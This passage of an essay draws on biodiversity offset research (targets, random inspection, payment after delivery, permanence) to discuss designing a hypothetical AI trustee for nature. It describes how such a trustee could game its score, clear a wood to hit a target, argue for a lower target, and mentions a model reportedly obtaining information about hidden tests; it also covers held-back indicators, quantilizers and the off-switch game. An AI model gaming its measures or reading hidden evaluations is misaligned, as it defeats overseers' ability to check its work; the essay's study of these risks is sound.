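- If it is above its target, the government may allow a controlled decline, and protecting what remains can count as compensation. Simmonds and colleagues would reserve this for common and widespread features whose loss the public accepts.

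A news release from the University of Queensland, where some of the researchers work, gives the example of a country that has promised to double the habitat of a threatened species. If the country has 10,000 hectares of that habitat and a project destroys 100, a proportionate rule would require the developer to restore 200, two for each one lost, bringing the total to 10,100. The government would still have to find the other 9,900 hectares needed to reach 20,000, so compensation would meet only part of the target.

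This approach makes some losses impossible to approve. If an ecosystem is at or below its target and nobody knows how to restore it, developers can't compensate for destroying it, so they have to leave it intact.

Governments have little experience of linking compensation to targets in this way. In 2019 Simmonds and colleagues knew of only one national policy that did so, a South African draft, but they point to existing measurable targets, such as the French government's pledge to maintain a population of 500 wolves. A government eager to build could set low targets, so they say that governments should set targets independently of compensation policy and give the targets priority over it.

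An AI trustee could have a similar objective, such as bringing a district's meadows up to 500 hectares and keeping them there. It would gain nothing by predicting that existing meadows were about to disappear, and it would have less reason to keep adding meadow once it reached 500 hectares. But the target doesn't limit how the trustee reaches it. The trustee could clear a wood to make room for the last 20 hectares, or keep buying surplus meadow to be more certain that it had reached the target. Someone else should also set the target, because a trustee rewarded for reaching it has a reason to argue for a lower one.

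### Outside checks

Independent evaluation against controls has been very good at finding failures. The comparison of Victoria's offsets with land whose owners enrolled later showed that much of the apparent gain would probably have happened anyway. But someone has to act on the findings, and zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that regulators rarely have the legal power to fine developers for failed offsets. In their 2019 review, compliance rates ranged from 4% to 75%, although the studies measured compliance in different ways. They cite evidence from other environmental policies that fining a firm improves compliance both at that firm and at others.

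Random inspection helps regulators find failures with few visits. Suppose 20 of 100 offset sites are failing. An inspector who visits ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, while an inspector who lets developers choose the ten may find none. To deter cheating, the fine has to be large enough to account for the chance of escaping inspection. If a landowner saves £50,000 by skipping the work and has a 10% chance of a visit, any fine below £500,000 leaves cheating profitable on average.

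Inspectors could also check an AI trustee by measuring something that isn't part of its objective. If the trustee's score counts plants, they could trap beetles at ten randomly chosen reserves. If the plant scores rose for several years while the beetles declined, that would be strong evidence that the score no longer tracked the goal.

*Towards positive net outcomes for biodiversity* offers a precedent for setting extra indicators beside a main one. It proposes safeguards to accompany a headline biodiversity indicator for the Dutch dairy industry. Such indicators can be uncertain. The study's estimate for one of them, the area of herb-rich grassland, was extrapolated from a small amount of data and was about three times the official figure for natural grassland, a similar but not identical category.

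Held-back indicators stay independent only while the trustee cannot learn what they are. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests, and a trustee with access to a council's files might find the locations of the beetle traps. Information can leak even if the trustee never looks for it. If a government tests 50 versions of a trustee and keeps the one whose reserves have the most beetles, it selects for high counts even though no version has seen them, including counts that are high only because of what grows beside the traps.

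Inspectors can slow this down by moving the traps, changing what they measure, and using the results only to decide when to investigate, never to rank trustees. Each use still reveals a little about the indicators, so a programme that runs for decades would need a supply of new ones.

### Payment after delivery, and gains that last

Paying only after a gain appears moves the risk of failure from nature to the seller. Dhond, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2026) compare ten schemes in *Permanence Risks to Biodiversity and Nature-Based Carbon Offsets* and show that the rules differ widely. The table gives six of the schemes.

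| Scheme | How long the gain must last | Main protection against failure |
|---|---|---|
| US wetland and stream banks | In perpetuity | Credits become available as the site meets ecological standards; sellers must set money aside |
| England's biodiversity net gain | At least 30 years | A legal agreement and a management plan; financial guarantees are optional |
| Canadian fish habitat | At least as long as the damage | The developer must adapt its methods if the offset misses its targets |
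| California forest carbon | 100 years | Projects put 8–20% of their credits into a shared reserve |
| Australian carbon credits | 25 or 100 years, as the seller chooses | The seller receives 5–20% fewer credits |
| UK Peatland Code | At least 30 years | Projects put 15% of their credits into a shared reserve |

The American banks have the strictest terms of these six, and researchers have found that most of their gains in wetland area were additional. That fits the case for payment after delivery, but the banks differ from other offsets in many ways, so the finding doesn't prove that the payment rule caused the additional gains.

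When a payment depends on a check, it is only as reliable as that check. Dhond and colleagues report that many biodiversity programmes monitor their sites for only five years. In several American stream projects, the number of fish species rose after restoration but returned to its earlier level within seven years.

Forests raise the same problem over a longer period. Wells simulated landscapes in which developers repeatedly cleared habitat and planted new woodland to replace it. Among the simulations that kept habitat quality at 95% or more of its starting level for the first ten years, 39% later fell below that threshold. For the amount of mature forest, 82% of the early successes later failed. When all development took place on existing forest, the offsets needed at least 45 years of protection to meet these targets, because new trees took that long to catch up with the 50-year-old trees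 they replaced. England's 30-year agreements may therefore be too short for woodland. The percentages depend on the simulated policies and landscapes, so they can't show how often real offsets will fail.

A reserve of spare credits works like insurance, but it can run short. California intended its reserve to last a century, but wildfire has already wiped out nearly a fifth of the credits. The scheme may have made this worse by rewarding projects for storing as much carbon as possible. Dhond and colleagues cite evidence that some projects neglected thinning and controlled burning, which would have reduced both their stored carbon and their risk of fire.

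Developers could reward an AI trustee in the same way, only after inspectors confirm that a gain has lasted. But they need frequent feedback, and the value of a wood planted in 2027 may not be clear until the 2070s. They would be tempted to reward the trustee for predicted gains instead, which would bring back the errors that payment after delivery was meant to avoid. Delaying the reward would also favour habitats that mature quickly, so the trustee might plant even fewer trees.

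Someone must also be responsible when a gain disappears. An AI system can't pay a fine, its developer may replace it within a year or two, and the company that runs it may fail long before the trees mature. In California the reserve is supposed to cover bankrupt projects as well, but officials don't check whether a project's owner is creditworthy. Setting money aside at the start and naming a human successor would protect the trees better than the trustee's promise.

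### Limits on how hard the trustee tries

A score often tracks the goal at first and then diverges from it, so designers could limit how strongly a trustee pursues the score. The simplest way is to stop early. For the nature reserve with a £50,000 budget, stopping at an equal split between plants and insects would have given the best result. Knowing when to stop is hard, but Karwowski and colleagues, who simulated this pattern, derived a rule that prevents results from getting worse if the designer knows how far the score can differ from the goal. If the designer has only a very cautious estimate of that difference, the trustee will stop while it could still do more good.

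Another approach is to choose at random among good options. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor (2016) described it in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those that experienced local ecologists might propose. It ranks them by score, keeps a top share (say, the best 10%), and picks one at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and one that would ruin the reserve scores highest only because of an error in the scoring. A trustee that maximises the score will always choose it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans has a 1% chance of choosing it, compared with 0.1% for someone who picks at random from all 1,000. Taylor proved more generally that if a quantilizer keeps a share *q* of the plans, its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from picking an ordinary plan at random, or ten times when the share is 10%.

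The guarantee is useful only if ordinary plans are fairly safe. If local practice is to sow ryegrass everywhere, a quantilizer will choose one of the better ryegrass plans. The risk also builds up, since a 1% annual chance of ruin becomes a 26% chance over 30 years.

Choosing cautiously loses value when the score is reasonably accurate. In the earlier model of 1,000 sites with normally distributed errors, a site picked at random from the top 10% has an expected true value of only about 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the highest-scoring site. But where a few sites had enormous typing errors, the top 10% were much better than the top 1%. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error to expect has to choose between losing some value for certain and risking a much larger loss.

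Combining several measures makes it harder to succeed on one at the expense of the rest. In Wells's simulations, 56% of scenarios met the target for habitat quality, but only 12% met the target for keeping mature forest, so a trustee judged on the first alone would often have seemed successful while mature forest declined. Adding measures doesn't remove the need to choose between them when they conflict. Protecting woodland for longer helped species that live in mature forest but harmed those that need young trees, so no single plan was best for both.

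Designers could also make the trustee uncertain about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows in a simple model that an AI system that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off, because the person's decision gives it information. This works less well for nature, because a person has to use the switch on nature's behalf. If a minister who wants a new port stops the trustee from objecting, the trustee learns what the minister wants but little about what the estuary needs.

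An uncertain trustee might also wait too long. If it burned a heath only when burning was best under every plausible way of valuing the heath, it might do nothing until the heath had turned into a birch wood, which was not the best outcome under any of them.

### Should a trustee maximise anything?

Under all these limits, the trustee is still trying to raise a score. Some researchers would rather give an AI system duties. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people they affect. The paper is about AI in general, but the idea fits how human trustees work. A solicitor who looks after a child's inheritance has to be loyal, careful and honest, and no court expects her to maximise a measure of the child's welfare.

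A trustee for a meadow might have a duty to let the flowers set seed before mowing, leave old trees standing, and ask the graziers and naturalists who know the place before changing anything. Under these duties, the trustee wouldn't be rewarded for producing more of anything, so it would have no reason to fill the district with one kind of grassland. Someone who has grazed animals there for 30 years may know that one corner floods, or that a rare butterfly uses the nettles that lower the meadow's habitat score.

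Some evidence supports involving local people. Dhond and colleagues describe offset and carbon projects in Uganda, India and Bolivia that displaced, excluded or underpaid communities, and argue that the resulting resentment can make the people best placed to protect the land care less about it. Consultation can also go wrong. In Nigeria, elites manipulated a forest-carbon scheme's procedures for their own benefit, so a trustee would have to consider who claims to speak for a place.

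The main objection is that nobody can enforce a duty without a measure. If a trustee only has to "have regard to" the butterfly, it can mention the butterfly in a report and drain the field anyway. Nature policy gives this objection some support. Dhond and colleagues note that Australia's federal offset policy relied on guidelines that were not legally binding, which let developers weaken their commitments after approval. A duty to consult may also achieve little if the trustee holds the meeting and ignores what people tell it.

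Supporters of duties can reply that courts routinely enforce vague duties by asking what a competent person would have done with the same information. An auditor could check whether the trustee visited the field, whom it asked, what they advised and why it disagreed. This would be slow and would need judges or inspectors who understand meadows. A language model can write a convincing justification for almost any decision, so the auditor would have to speak to the graziers as well as read the file.

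Duties also need measurements to show whether they are working. Mowing after the flowers set seed is a precise rule, but following it doesn't show whether the meadow is recovering. If the butterfly disappears while the trustee follows every rule, someone should notice and ask why.

It would probably work best to give the duties to the trustee and the measures to the people who supervise it. The supervisors could investigate when beetle or butterfly numbers fall, without promising the trustee anything if they rise. This separation is easy to lose, for example if the supervisors start renewing the trustee's contract whenever the butterfly count goes up.
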